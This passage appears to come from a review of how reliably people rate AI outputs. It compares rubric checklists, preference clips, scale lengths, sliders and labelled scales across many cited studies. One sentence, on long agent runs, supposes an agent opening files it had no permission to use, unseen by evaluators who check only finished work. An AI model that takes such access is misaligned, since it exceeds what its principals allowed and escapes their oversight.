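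Macro-F1 shows a similar gap. It scores a rater on "yes" verdicts by combining how many of the correct ones the rater finds with how many of the rater's own are right, does the same for "no", and averages the two scores. Physicians scored 0.904 in the study by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, but 0.672 on HealthBench, according to *MeditronFO* (2026).

The wording of the criteria probably explains part of the gap. The HealthBench judgements use 34 general criteria that recur across conversations, while each of the other benchmark's criteria applies to a single case. *ExecRubrics* (2026) cites earlier assessment research which found that raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently or fall back on their overall impression. The comparison also favours the laboratory cases, because a verdict that a fourth physician has settled is a more stable standard than a single colleague's opinion. Even in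 those cases, agreement varied with the type of criterion, with a macro-F1 of 0.962 for criteria about calculations and 0.801 for criteria about applying medical evidence to the patient.

General criteria can also fail to separate good answers from bad ones. In *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026), AI judges compared physicians' answers with deliberately poor ones. The judges often marked both answers as meeting broad criteria, which produced many ties. They identified the better answer more often when the criteria were written for the specific question. The study tested only AI judges, so people might do better with broad criteria.

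Yes/no questions seem to remove most of the effect of some raters being stricter than others. On HealthBench, the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and the criterion for 15.8%. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the remaining 81.8% as noise in how physicians judge particular cases, but this overstates the noise. Their model has no term for the answer, so the remainder also includes real differences between answers that both physicians noticed.

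They also found no clear link between the length of an answer and disagreement about it. Missing information mattered more. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation had missing context or ambiguity that more information could have resolved, compared with 13.2% of cases without such uncertainty. Length may affect raters less when they judge a single criterion, because they only have to look for one thing.

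A longer answer can get a higher total score because it has more chances to satisfy criteria. Zhao, Yang and colleagues asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers, and an automated grader scored them against the checklists. Scores rose by 0.058 (out of a maximum of 1) for every 1,000 extra characters, which is twice the gap between the second- and third-placed systems on the laboratory cases. Some of the increase may be deserved, since detailed answers can contain more of what the physicians wanted. Correcting for length did not change the ranking on the laboratory cases. HealthBench Professional, a later version for clinicians' questions, adjusts scores for length, and *InclusionMed* (2026) follows its scoring procedure.

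Work can also satisfy every item on a checklist and still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed checklists for each freelance project but returned to a single overall judgement, because some work, especially in design, met the criteria without reaching professional standards.

Finally, someone has to decide how much each item on the checklist counts. In the benchmark by Zhao, Yang and colleagues, an answer with any safety-critical error gets no points, however good the rest is. Raters no longer disagree about how much one serious error should count, but only because whoever wrote the checklist decided it for them.

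### Clips of behaviour and long agent runs

People also judge behaviour, such as the movements of a simulated robot. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) was an early demonstration of training from human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per choice on average.

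Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Their method treats a clip's reward as the sum of the rewards of its frames, so a choice between two long clips doesn't show which frames made the rater prefer one. Raters needed a while just to understand what was happening, so very short clips wasted their time. Above a certain length, judging time grew in proportion to clip length, and the researchers tried to use the shortest length at which this was true.

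The robot tasks would have needed many more comparisons to get the same results if raters had compared single frames instead of clips. In the Atari games, raters often found longer clips easier to compare because they showed more context. The agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Qbert, and the researchers suspected this was because short clips of that game were confusing. These findings concern how useful the comparisons were for training, not how often raters agreed.

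A modern agent can work for hours, and a rater would learn almost nothing from two seconds of that work. There is little direct evidence on how consistently people judge such runs from beginning to end. The evaluators for GDPval and the Remote Labor Index saw only the finished work, which kept their task manageable but hid how the agent had worked. For example, an evaluator can't tell from a finished spreadsheet that the agent opened files it had no permission to use.

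The alternative is to divide the run into steps. Shan and Shao describe training methods that score each step against its own criteria, usually with an AI model or an automatic check as the judge. Human raters who scored individual steps would face the same trade-off as with summaries. A wrong assumption at step 12 may look harmless until step 200, and a rater who sees the steps one at a time may approve all of them.

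## Why should the number of scale points affect reliability at all?

Most of the errors described so far happen before a rater picks a score. She may miss a false claim, be tired, or have no firm opinion. The number of scale points affects only the last step, when she turns her opinion into a score. A short scale discards part of her opinion, while a long one may make the choice harder, so that she chooses less consistently. We can calculate the size of the first effect, but we need experiments to measure the second.

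### What rounding costs

Suppose the true quality of a batch of answers has a standard deviation of 15 points on a slider from 0 to 100, and each rater's error also has a standard deviation of 15. The variance of one rater's scores is then 225 + 225 = 450. Two raters' scores share only the variance that comes from quality, so they correlate at 225/450 = 0.50.

Now divide the slider into equal bands of width $w$ and record only the band. This moves each score by up to half a band in either direction, which adds about $w^2/12$ to the variance:

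$$\text{correlation} \approx \frac{225}{225 + 225 + w^2/12}$$

Ten bands of 10 points add only 8 to the variance of 450, and five bands of 20 points add 33. The approximation fails with two options, but an exact formula exists for raters whose scores are normally distributed and who call the better half of the answers good. The correlation between two such raters is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin(0.50)$, or 0.33. The second row of the table repeats the calculation for more precise raters.

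| Rater's error | Slider | Ten options | Five options | Good/bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| 5 points | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.71 |

Both rows describe realistic raters. In the earlier comparison of expert and crowd ratings of summaries, crowd workers' ratings correlated with each other at 0.48 to 0.50, and experts' ratings of factual consistency correlated at 0.90.

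For the imprecise raters, the slider is hardly better than five options. Their scores are already off by about 15 points, and rounding to five options moves them by only a few more, so steps much finer than the rater's own error add almost nothing. A coarse scale reduces reliability more for precise raters. To match one rater using a slider, a developer would need to average two raters using good/bad if the raters are imprecise, and between three and four if they are precise.

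Extra options never reduce reliability in this calculation because it assumes that a rater's error stays the same however many options she has. The case for coarse scales depends on the error growing with the number of options. It could grow because choosing among 101 positions takes effort, and a rater in a hurry may click only roughly the right area. Most of the positions also have no description, so she has to decide what a 71 means and may decide differently the next day. A long scale also leaves more room for personal habits, like Ben's habit of keeping all his scores between 74 and 86.

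Five options would be more reliable than a slider if raters' error on the slider were slightly larger. For the imprecise raters, the two would be equally reliable if the error on the slider were 16.1 points instead of 15. That error would have to reach 21 points for the slider to be only as reliable as good/bad. For the precise raters, the error on the slider would have to rise from 5 points to 7.6 for it to be only as reliable as five options, and to 9.5 for good/bad.

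### How many levels can people tell apart?

One reason to expect more error on scales with more points is that people can distinguish only so many levels. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments in which people identified simple stimuli one at a time. They could identify about six pitches, or about four strengths of salt solution, without confusing them. The average across the experiments was about 6.5 levels. Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, credit Miller's article with strengthening the case for seven-point scales. They also note that Garner disagreed in 1960, suggesting that ratings carry the most information with more than 20 options.

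Even if raters can distinguish only seven levels, a scale with more than seven options may be more reliable, because rounding to the nearest option adds error to the rater's own. By Miller's measure, the precise raters in the table can reliably distinguish only about three levels of quality, but their correlation rises from 0.79 to 0.87 when the scale goes from five options to ten.

One experiment in Miller's review also suggests that extra options can be harmless. People judged the position of a pointer between two marks. Some could answer with any number from 0 to 100, and others could choose only from the positions the experimenters used. Both groups' answers carried about the same amount of information.

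Still, identifying a tone is very different from judging an essay. *User Experience Rating Scales with 7, 11, or 101 Points* describes a 1980 review by Cox, who recommended five to nine options but found it ironic that this matched Miller's number, since Miller's evidence was "not directly relevant". Viswanathan and Sudman (1992), in *Maximum Versus Meaningful Discrimination in Scale Responses*, explain that this is because Miller's evidence concerned perception rather than memory.

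They also distinguish the number of levels people can tell apart from the number they normally think in. A shopper who thinks of breakfast cereals as simply high or low in calories can still rate them on a five-point scale, and may do so consistently. But the difference between her 4s and 5s may not affect what she buys. A longer scale can therefore be more reliable but less valid. In their experiments, people used fewer scale points to rate product qualities that they had sorted into fewer groups.

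### Simulated raters

Many recommendations for seven-point scales rest partly on computer simulations. In *The Effect of Number of Rating Scale Categories on Levels of Interrater Reliability* (1985), Cicchetti, Showalter and Tyrer simulated pairs of raters scoring 200 cases on scales with 2 to 100 points. Reliability rose steeply up to seven points and very little after that. When the raters gave identical scores 60% of the time, the intraclass correlation was 0.54 for seven points and 0.59 for 100.

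However, the simulation held the rate of identical scores constant for every scale length, whereas real raters match less often on longer scales. Fixing the rate also nearly determines the result. If the disagreements are scattered evenly over a scale with $k$ points, the coefficient is

$$\frac{0.60 - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

This gives 0.20 for two points, 0.53 for seven and 0.60 for 100. The last two are within 0.01 of the simulated values. The curve flattens around seven points because chance agreement, $1/k$, is already small there. The curve doesn't measure how well people can use a longer scale.

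Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, simulated answers to 30 related questions with two to nine options each. Reliability and validity improved as options were added, but hardly at all beyond seven. Lozano and colleagues recommend four to seven options. Bandalos and Enders, in *The Effects of Nonnormality and Number of Response Categories on Reliability*, also found that the gains ended at five or seven points. Both results show the same diminishing returns as the rounding calculation. Lozano and colleagues warn against offering more options than people can tell apart, but their simulation doesn't test the effect of doing so.

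Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated ratings on scales with different numbers of options. When error stayed constant, scores followed the true values more closely as options were added, but the improvement levelled off somewhere between five and ten options. When error grew with every added option, the best number of options was seven, five or four, depending on how fast the error grew.

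Sun and colleagues consider growing error the more realistic assumption, but they chose the growth rates instead of measuring them. Even in the mildest case, the error was ten times as large with twenty options as with two. If quality has a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier example, the error rises from 0.75 points to 7.5 in the mildest case and from 3 points to 30 in the most severe. A short scale will do better under assumptions like these, but we can't learn from the simulation whether people's errors grow anywhere near that fast.

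### One restaurant, eleven scales

Preston and Colman asked 149 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, to each pick a shop or restaurant they had visited and rate five aspects of its service, such as promptness. Each person gave these ratings 11 times in one questionnaire, once on each scale with 2 to 11 options and once on a scale from 0 to 100, with the scales in random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the same questionnaire again.

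Respondents also gave the shop or restaurant an overall score from 0 to 100, which served as a check on validity. They scored each scale from 0 to 100 for how easy it was to use and how well it let them express their feelings.

| Options | Test-retest reliability | Correlation with overall score | Ease of use | Expressing feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 78.6 | 17.8 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81.4 | 40.0 |
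| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 83.7 | 63.7 |
| 6 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 81.3 | 63.4 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82.3 | 69.0 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 81.5 | 68.8 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81.0 | 72.9 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83.2 | 76.0 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 76.7 | 73.1 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74.1 | 79.3 |

Reliability rose from the shortest scales to those with eight or nine options, then declined. The two-point scale was significantly less reliable than the scales with six to ten options, and the 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than those with eight or nine. The differences between the five-point and seven-point scales, and between the two-point and 101-point scales, could be due to chance.

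The decline in reliability at the top is evidence that error can grow with the number of options. Error made up 6% of the variance in scores on the nine-point scale (reliability 0.94) and 10% on the 101-point scale (0.90). If the real differences between respondents' opinions were equally large on both scales, the typical error was about a third larger on the 101-point scale. An increase of that size is enough to cancel the slider's advantage over five options for the imprecise raters in the earlier example, but not for the precise ones.

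But respondents wrote down a number on the 101-point scale, whereas they circled a printed one on the other scales. The drop could come from this difference in format instead of the number of options. Reliability also fell slightly at 11 options, where respondents still circled a number, but that drop was not significant.

The longest scale did well in other respects. It tied for the highest correlation with the overall score, though the scales did not differ significantly on this measure and the overall score used the same 0-to-100 range. It also separated the most satisfied third of customers from the least satisfied third significantly better than the three-point scale did. Preston and Colman generally recommend seven, nine or ten options, but suggest five or even three when people are short of time.

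### Why other studies disagree

In 1971, Matell and Jacoby compared scales with 2 to 19 options and concluded that the number of options did not affect reliability or validity. *The Relationship Between Number of Response Categories and Reliability of Likert-Type Questionnaires* suggests why results vary. Graduate students filled in two questionnaires on scales with two to seven options. Adding options raised reliability when total scores varied little on a short scale, but not when opinions were widely divided.

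If people either love or hate something, two options capture most of their opinions. The rounding calculation similarly shows that coarse scales lose more information when answers vary less in quality. For raters with an error of 5 points, replacing a slider with ten options lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.87 if quality has a standard deviation of 15, but from 0.50 to 0.43 if the standard deviation is 5. Fine scales should therefore help more when a developer compares strong models whose answers are nearly equally good.

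*How Many Scale Points Should I Include for Attitudinal Questions* (Maitland, 2009) summarises survey research that disagrees on which scale length is most reliable. A 1997 review by Krosnick and Fabrigar found that scales with five to seven points were the most reliable. Alwin's 2007 analysis of more than 300 survey questions, each asked repeatedly of the same people, found that two-point scales were the most reliable, followed by four, five and nine points. Two-point scales may do well because they record only which side someone is on, and people change sides less often than they change how strongly they feel.

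The largest experiment also favoured a fairly short scale. *Choosing the Number of Categories in Agree-Disagree Scales* (Revilla, Saris and Krosnick, 2009) found that five options gave better data than seven or eleven. It used the European Social Survey, which interviewed about 50,000 people in 25 countries and randomly assigned them to different versions of some questions.

Revilla and colleagues count a scale as better if a larger share of the variation in its answers comes from the opinion itself, rather than from random error or personal habits of using that type of scale. If 10% of the variation is random error and habits account for 15% of the rest, the opinion accounts for 0.90 × 0.85, or about 77%, of the variation.

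A test-retest correlation would be 0.90 in this case, because respondents repeat their scoring habits as well as their opinions. Each of Preston and Colman's respondents rated only one business, so a respondent who always gives high scores would have looked reliable. This may be part of why Preston and Colman favoured longer scales than Revilla and colleagues did.

Labels could also explain the result. Nearly all the five-point scales in the European survey had a verbal label for every option, while the longer ones had labels only at the ends. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of fewer options from the effect of clearer ones.

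Saris and Gallhofer defend scales with up to 11 points. They argue that other researchers mistake differences in how people use a scale for random error, and they recommend unambiguous end points, such as "completely disagree", to reduce those differences. If they are right, standardising each rater's scores could also remove some of the noise from long scales, provided each rater scores enough items.

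Newer research on sliders is just as divided. Sun and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Simms and colleagues in which a slider version of a personality questionnaire did worse than a six-option version on several measures of validity. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Haslbeck and colleagues, who randomly assigned people either a seven-point scale or a slider to report their moods six times a day for two weeks. The slider ratings correlated more strongly with separate measures of mental health problems.

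*User Experience Rating Scales with 7, 11, or 101 Points* found no difference in reliability or validity between the three scale lengths when people rated how usable a product was. But it had only 58 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference as small as the one between 0.94 and 0.90.

The evidence that sliders take more effort is stronger. The same paper describes an online survey experiment in which a slider took longer and produced more missing answers than 20-point alternatives. It also describes a study of 400 women at a breast clinic, 11% of whom filled in a line scale incorrectly. Trained, paid raters would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

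### Labels and midpoints

Krosnick, Holbrook and Visser report in *Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging* that people give better data when every option has a verbal label. The labels should also be evenly spaced in meaning. "Very good, good, poor" is unevenly spaced because "good" is much closer to "very good" than to "poor".

Labels can also protect against irrelevant influences. *Should I label all scale points or just the end points* describes web experiments in which the colour of a scale's shading affected people's responses unless every option had a label. This gives short scales a practical advantage, because nobody can write 101 labels that people would tell apart. A rater who reads "4: correct, but leaves out something useful" has much less to decide than one who must place the same answer on an unlabelled line.

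Krosnick and colleagues recommend about seven points for two-sided scales, such as dislike to like, and about five for one-sided scales, such as not at all important to extremely important. *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs* also found that, on two-sided scales, seven points gave more accurate measurements than three, five or nine. A helpfulness score is one-sided, while a scale from "A much better" to "B much better" is two-sided, so they may need different numbers of points.

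Two-sided questions also work better in two steps, according to Krosnick and colleagues. An interviewer first asks whether someone likes bananas, dislikes them or neither, and then asks how much they like or dislike them. This takes less time than offering all seven options at once, and the answers are more reliable. A rater comparing two AI answers could first choose A, B or a tie, and then say how much better the chosen answer is.

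The middle option is a problem on very short scales. Some people choose it because their opinion is in the middle, and others, as Maitland notes, because it saves them from working out what they think. Alwin found that three-point scales were less reliable than two-point or four-point ones, but that the midpoint of a five-point scale did not clearly lower reliability. Preston and Colman's three-point scale also had the lowest reliability of the 11 scales they compared, although it wasn't significantly less reliable than the two-point or four-point scale.

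Rounding can't explain this, because the imprecise raters in the earlier example would have a higher correlation with three equal bands (0.40) than with good/bad (0.33). A more likely explanation is that people who are unsure may choose the middle one day and a side the next. Adding "neutral" to a thumbs-up/thumbs-down button could therefore make the ratings less consistent.

### From shops to AI answers

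An attitude survey usually measures differences between people, whereas a developer wants to measure differences between outputs. Viswanathan and Sudman consider the choice of options especially important in the second case. Surveys also often combine several answers into one score, so coarse options do less harm, as on a checklist. Preston and Colman's two-point scale, used for five questions, still gave six possible totals. A single thumbs-up on an AI answer has no other questions to restore the lost detail, so survey results probably understate the harm done by very coarse scales.

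Survey respondents also already know what they are rating. A customer can hardly be wrong about whether she liked a restaurant, but someone rating an AI output can easily miss an invented citation. If most of the rater's error comes from reading and checking, it should be about the same on any scale. Adding options would then do little harm, but it wouldn't help much either, because the error is already large compared with the steps between options.

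Experience with a scale could also affect reliability. Preston and Colman's respondents used each scale for only a few answers at a time, while a professional rater may use the same scale hundreds of times a day. Practice could make raters more consistent on a slider, as it seems to have done for the translation raters whose scores gradually became less dependent on the previous sentence. But raters could also get into the habit of clicking on the same few positions, which would effectively turn the slider into a short scale without labels.

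## Do people rate AI outputs more reliably on coarse scales?

Survey research did not settle the question, and only a few experiments have tested it directly by having people rate computer-generated outputs on scales of different lengths. Most found small differences in reliability, and some of the larger differences were probably caused by something other than the number of points.

### Seven points against a slider

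*Discrete vs. Continuous Rating Scales for Language Evaluation in NLP* (Belz and Kow, 2011) compared a seven-point scale with a slider on two kinds of short text. In one task, 22 university staff each rated 22 weather forecasts, most of them computer-generated. In the other, eight linguistics students each rated 112 descriptions of pictured objects, such as "the small blue fan". In each task, one group used seven labelled options and another group used the slider. Everyone judged how well the text read and how clear it was.

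Belz and Kow measured agreement with Kendall's W, which doesn't penalise near misses on a long scale the way exact agreement does. In each task, one of the two groups did all its ratings twice, so the table has two values for that group:

| Task and quality | Seven points | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions, fluency | 0.640 | 0.676, then 0.729 |
| Image descriptions, clarity | 0.598 | 0.471, then 0.595 |
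| Weather forecasts, readability | 0.533, then 0.488 | 0.480 |
| Weather forecasts, clarity | 0.497, then 0.453 | 0.485 |

The largest difference in agreement between the scales in their first runs is 0.127, for the clarity of image descriptions. But the slider group's agreement on that question changed by 0.124 between its first and second runs, so differences of this size are weak evidence that either scale is more reliable.

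When raters scored the same outputs twice, their first and second scores correlated at 0.656 and 0.704 on the seven-point scale, and at 0.666 and 0.593 on the slider. Belz and Kow call the seven-point scale marginally more stable. However, the seven-point group rated forecasts twice and the slider group rated image descriptions twice, so the difference could come from the task or the raters rather than the scale.

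In three of the four cases, slider ratings showed statistically significant differences between slightly more pairs of systems than seven-point ratings did. Across all four, the totals were 73 of 166 pairs for the slider and 69 for the seven-point scale. The scales were also about equally valid. In a separate experiment, people tried to identify the right image from its description. Their success rate for each system correlated with its clarity ratings at 0.906 for the seven-point scale and at 0.870 and 0.927 for the slider. The raters strongly preferred the slider.

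Han, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar comparison in *Baby Bear*, asking crowd workers to judge how positive 100 human-written product reviews were. Each review received ten ratings in each of three formats: seven labelled points, a slider with a handle to drag, and a blank line to click on. The intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.74 for both the seven-point scale and the slider, and 0.64 for the blank line. The slider and the blank line both recorded a position from 0 to 100, so the number of points can't explain the gap between those two.

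Han and colleagues then had people use the slider to rate conversational replies, most of which came from chatbots. The correlation between raters was only about 0.3. Agreement depended far more on what people were judging than on which of the three formats they used.

### Catching careless raters

A slider might also make careless raters easier to spot. In *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Graham, Baldwin and colleagues (2013) asked crowd workers whether translations were fluent. Some answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and others used a slider with the same two ends.

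Each batch of 100 sentences included ten exact repeats and ten damaged copies of translations. The researchers damaged a translation by picking two of its words at random and inserting each again elsewhere in the sentence. For each worker, they compared the score gap between sentences and their exact repeats with the score gap between sentences and their damaged copies. The first gap should be small and the second large for a careful worker, while the two should be about the same size for someone who clicks at random.

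Workers passed if a statistical test showed, at the 5% level, that their scores changed more when an output was damaged than when it was repeated. Only 13.1% of the slider workers passed, and they supplied 23.5% of the judgements. Graham and colleagues stress that the test is strict and that many of those who failed were probably working in good faith.

To compare the formats, they sorted the slider scores into categories and calculated kappa:

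| Format and treatment | Same rater, five categories | Different raters, five categories | Different raters, two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five points, all workers | 0.505 | 0.160 | |
| Five points, workers who passed | 0.517 | 0.084 | |
| Slider, all workers | 0.496 | 0.119 | 0.331 |
| Slider, workers who passed | 0.647 | 0.128 | 0.335 |
| Slider, standardised, all workers | | 0.127 | 0.510 |
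| Slider, standardised, workers who passed | | 0.169 | 0.475 |

Graham and colleagues summarise the gains in kappa as up to 0.101 within raters and up to 0.144 between raters. The 0.101 comes from sorting the scores into four categories, and their table shows a larger gain with five. But these gains don't show that people rate more consistently on a slider, because before any raters were removed, the slider was slightly less reliable than the five-point scale, both within and between raters.

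The gain in raters' agreement with themselves came from dropping about seven in eight workers. Part of that gain is circular, because the check favours workers who gave repeated sentences similar scores, and the researchers measured self-agreement on the same repeats. Agreement between raters isn't circular in this way, and the check alone raised it by only 0.004 to 0.010.

The gain in agreement between raters came from standardising their scores. With two categories, standardising all the workers' scores raised kappa from 0.331 to 0.510. Keeping only the workers who passed the check then lowered it to 0.475. Graham and colleagues advise caution about agreement on standardised scores, because it rises even when the careless workers are still included.

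The slider may still have helped make the check possible. On a five-point scale, the same check hardly changed how well raters agreed with themselves and reduced how well they agreed with each other. Two misplaced words might lower a sentence's score by ten points on a slider but not by a whole category on a five-point scale. A developer using a short scale could damage the sentences more severely, but the check would then catch only the most careless raters.

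Ratings can be standardised without a slider. Kreutzer and colleagues standardised five-point ratings of translations, and *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) also standardised ratings within each rater. In that study, standardising raised alpha for grammaticality from 0.18 to 0.41. But it must have lowered agreement on at least one other measure, because the highest alpha was 0.79 before standardisation and none was above 0.51 afterwards.

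### The same robot clips, rated twice

In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) tested self-agreement on coarse and fine scales more directly. They showed 90 crowd workers 100 three-second clips of a robot trying to press a button, then showed them the same clips again without telling them. Half of the workers rated each movement good or bad, and the other half gave it a whole number from 0 to 10. Three robotics experts who tried the study beforehand didn't notice the repetition.

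The raters who judged clips as good or bad, a task chosen for its simplicity, gave the same answer both times for 76.3% of the clips. That corresponds to a slip in about one judgement in seven, by the earlier self-agreement formula.

The 0-to-10 raters repeated their exact score only 25.2% of the time. Yu and colleagues also counted near misses as agreement, and the difference from good/bad disappeared once they allowed a gap of two points. The last two columns below are my calculations, which assume that a rater uses every answer equally often:

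| Format | What counts as agreement | Self-agreement | Expected by chance | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good/bad | Same answer | 76.3% | 50% | 0.53 |
| 0 to 10 | Same number | 25.2% | 9% | 0.18 |
| 0 to 10 | Within one point | 58.2% | 26% | 0.44 |
| 0 to 10 | Within two points | 77.7% | 40% | 0.63 |

A tolerance of two points is generous, since a 5 then matches anything from 3 to 7. But random answers would still match less often under this rule than on a good/bad scale, so the longer scale has higher agreement after correcting for chance.

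That ranking may not hold for real raters, who rarely use every answer equally often. If someone gives only scores from 5 to 10, two random scores from that range will be within two points of each other 67% of the time. Correcting the 77.7% self-agreement for chance then gives only 0.33. Similarly, if someone using the good/bad scale answers "good" 70% of the time, chance agreement is 58%, and the corrected value falls from 0.53 to 0.44. The agreement percentages alone therefore can't show which format was more reliable.

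The tolerance is also arbitrary, and a wide enough one would make any scale look consistent. A fairer test would split each person's 0-to-10 scores into a high half and a low half, so that both scales had two possible answers, and then count how often a clip changed halves between sessions.

Yu and colleagues also tested whether each person's ratings as a whole had changed between the sessions. They found a significant change for 15 of the 45 good/bad raters and 27 of the 45 scalar raters. Part of this difference comes from the test, which can detect smaller changes in finer data. Before the researchers' correction for running many tests, a shift of about 0.28 standard deviations is significant on a fine scale with 100 ratings per session, but good/bad answers need a shift of about 0.36.

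The scalar raters probably drifted more, though. The average rating moved by more than 5% of the scale's range for 41 scalar raters and 33 good/bad raters. Random slips alone would cause a shift that large for about a quarter of good/bad raters but very few scalar raters, so the real difference in drift may be larger than the difference between these counts.

Greater drift didn't make the scores noticeably less valid. Yu and colleagues compared the ratings with three quantities that learning algorithms try to estimate from human feedback, such as how much better a movement was than the robot's usual movement from that position. The correlations didn't differ significantly between the two formats, with p-values from 0.75 to 0.97. There could still be a modest difference in validity, because groups of 45 might be too small to detect one.

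The longer scale added almost no time. The whole study took an average of 29 minutes 22 seconds with good/bad ratings and 29 minutes 56 seconds with scores from 0 to 10.

### Finding each rater's line between good and bad

A score from 0 to 10 doesn't show where a rater draws the line between good and bad. A rater who, like Ben, uses a narrow, high range might give mistakes a 7 and good movements a 9. A fixed cut-off at 5 would then count every mistake as good.

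Yu and colleagues designed a method called STEADY to find the line from the scores themselves. It works in four steps:

1. Take the rater's first 20 scores and put those above the average in a positive group and the rest in a negative group.
2. Try each new score in both groups and keep it in whichever one leaves the two groups further apart. The measure of distance is how far, on average, scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's.
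3. Give the score a weight. A score on the far side of its group's average, away from the other group, counts for more than one that lies between the two.
4. If a new score could plausibly belong to either group, move the lowest positive score into the negative group and the highest negative score into the positive group, which reduces the overlap.

The result is a positive or negative label with a strength attached. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model on each person's ratings, using this label as the reward in an existing learning algorithm. They then ran each model ten times on the real robot and scored its performance on a scale from −50 to 14.

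Models trained with STEADY scored on average 4.22 points higher than models trained on good/bad ratings, and 5.12 points higher than models trained on the original 0-to-10 scores (minus 5, so that low scores became negative). Training on the original scores was therefore about 0.9 points worse than training on good/bad ratings. Converting the scores to good or bad with a cut-off at 5 hardly helped. Using the average of the last 20 scores as the cut-off did even worse, perhaps because it labels some good movements as bad when the robot has recently been doing well.

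These results suggest that scores from 0 to 10 contain useful information that good/bad ratings leave out, but that using it takes careful processing. However, Yu and colleagues tested STEADY on data from the same raters whose behaviour had inspired it. Its advantage may be smaller with new raters or on a harder task.

### Twelve people and three ranges

The comparisons so far gave different scales to different people. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same twelve graduate students rate the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The sessions for different scales were at least about a week apart. The items came from six datasets, covering tasks such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and rating how toxic a text is.

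Students could give fractional ratings on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the scale's range, not the number of available answers.

The intraclass correlation for the students' average scores was 0.957 on 0 to 5, 0.941 on 0 to 10 and 0.953 on 0 to 100. Averaging twelve people hides most of the noise, so the table converts these figures to the reliability of one person. It also gives the two datasets that are closest to ordinary feedback on AI outputs:

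| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Answers to open-ended questions (25) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Summaries (25) | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

Across all items, ratings on a 0 to 100 scale were nearly as reliable as those on 0 to 5, and ratings on 0 to 10 were the least reliable. The drop at 0 to 10 came mainly from the six men, whose averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.836 on that scale, compared with 0.904 on 0 to 5 and 0.898 on 0 to 100. For the six women, all three figures were between 0.920 and 0.933. The 0 to 5 scale was the most reliable for open-ended answers and the 0 to 100 scale was the most reliable for summaries, but each dataset had only 25 items, so either result could be partly due to chance.

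Li and colleagues put more emphasis on how well people agreed with AI judges. The students' average scores agreed best with the averages of six AI models on the 0-to-5 scale, at 0.853, compared with 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100. But this agreement also depends on how the models use numbers, so people aren't necessarily most reliable on the scale where they agree best with the models. For summaries, people were most reliable on 0 to 100 but agreed best with the models on 0 to 5. For open-ended answers, they were most reliable on 0 to 5 but agreed best with the models on 0 to 10.

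AI judges can also lose information on very short scales. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026), the judges' sentiment scores correlated least with human labels on three-point scales, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90.

### Instructions and reference points

Some of the largest differences come from projects that changed the instructions along with the scale. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which describes a translation system for 1,600 languages, compared three ways of rating translations in 14 language directions. One was a simplified error-marking method that gives a score from 0 to 100. The other two used a five-point scale to rate how well a translation preserved the meaning, and one of these added rules about formality and about consistency with the rest of the paragraph.

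The average alpha, using squared distances, was 0.44 for the 0-to-100 method, 0.57 for the basic five-point scale and 0.80 for the five-point scale with extra rules. The basic five-point scale had a higher alpha than the 0-to-100 method in 13 of the 14 directions, which suggests that coarse scales are more reliable. However, the extra rules may have mattered more than the number of points, because the two five-point scales differ by 0.23, while the basic one and the 0-to-100 method differ by 0.13.

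Two other features of the project favour the five-point scales. Scores from the 0-to-100 method bunched near the top, which lowers alpha even if raters are equally careful. The team also sent back batches of ratings made with the extra rules if too many were two or more points apart. If the team did this in the comparison too, that would have raised agreement for reasons unrelated to the scale.

*Omnilingual MT* chose its basic five-point scale partly because earlier research had found that it gave better agreement than "direct assessment", which usually means rating translations on a slider. But the cited experiment, in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022), compared a four-point version of the meaning scale with a five-point version of direct assessment, so it didn't test a slider.

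Professional translators had an average Fleiss' kappa of 0.55 on the four-point scale and 0.43 on the five-point one. The number of categories could explain nearly all of this gap. If raters use every category equally often, a kappa of 0.43 on five points means they choose the same category 54% of the time and disagree 46% of the time, or about 11.4% for each of the four boundaries between categories. At the same rate per boundary, raters using a four-point scale, which has three boundaries, would disagree 34% of the time, and kappa would be 0.54.

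The instructions probably helped as well, since Licht and colleagues report that a later study with a five-point meaning scale confirmed their findings. Each point had a definition with examples, and the translators judged only whether the meaning matched. They could ignore awkward phrasing, on which people's standards differ more.

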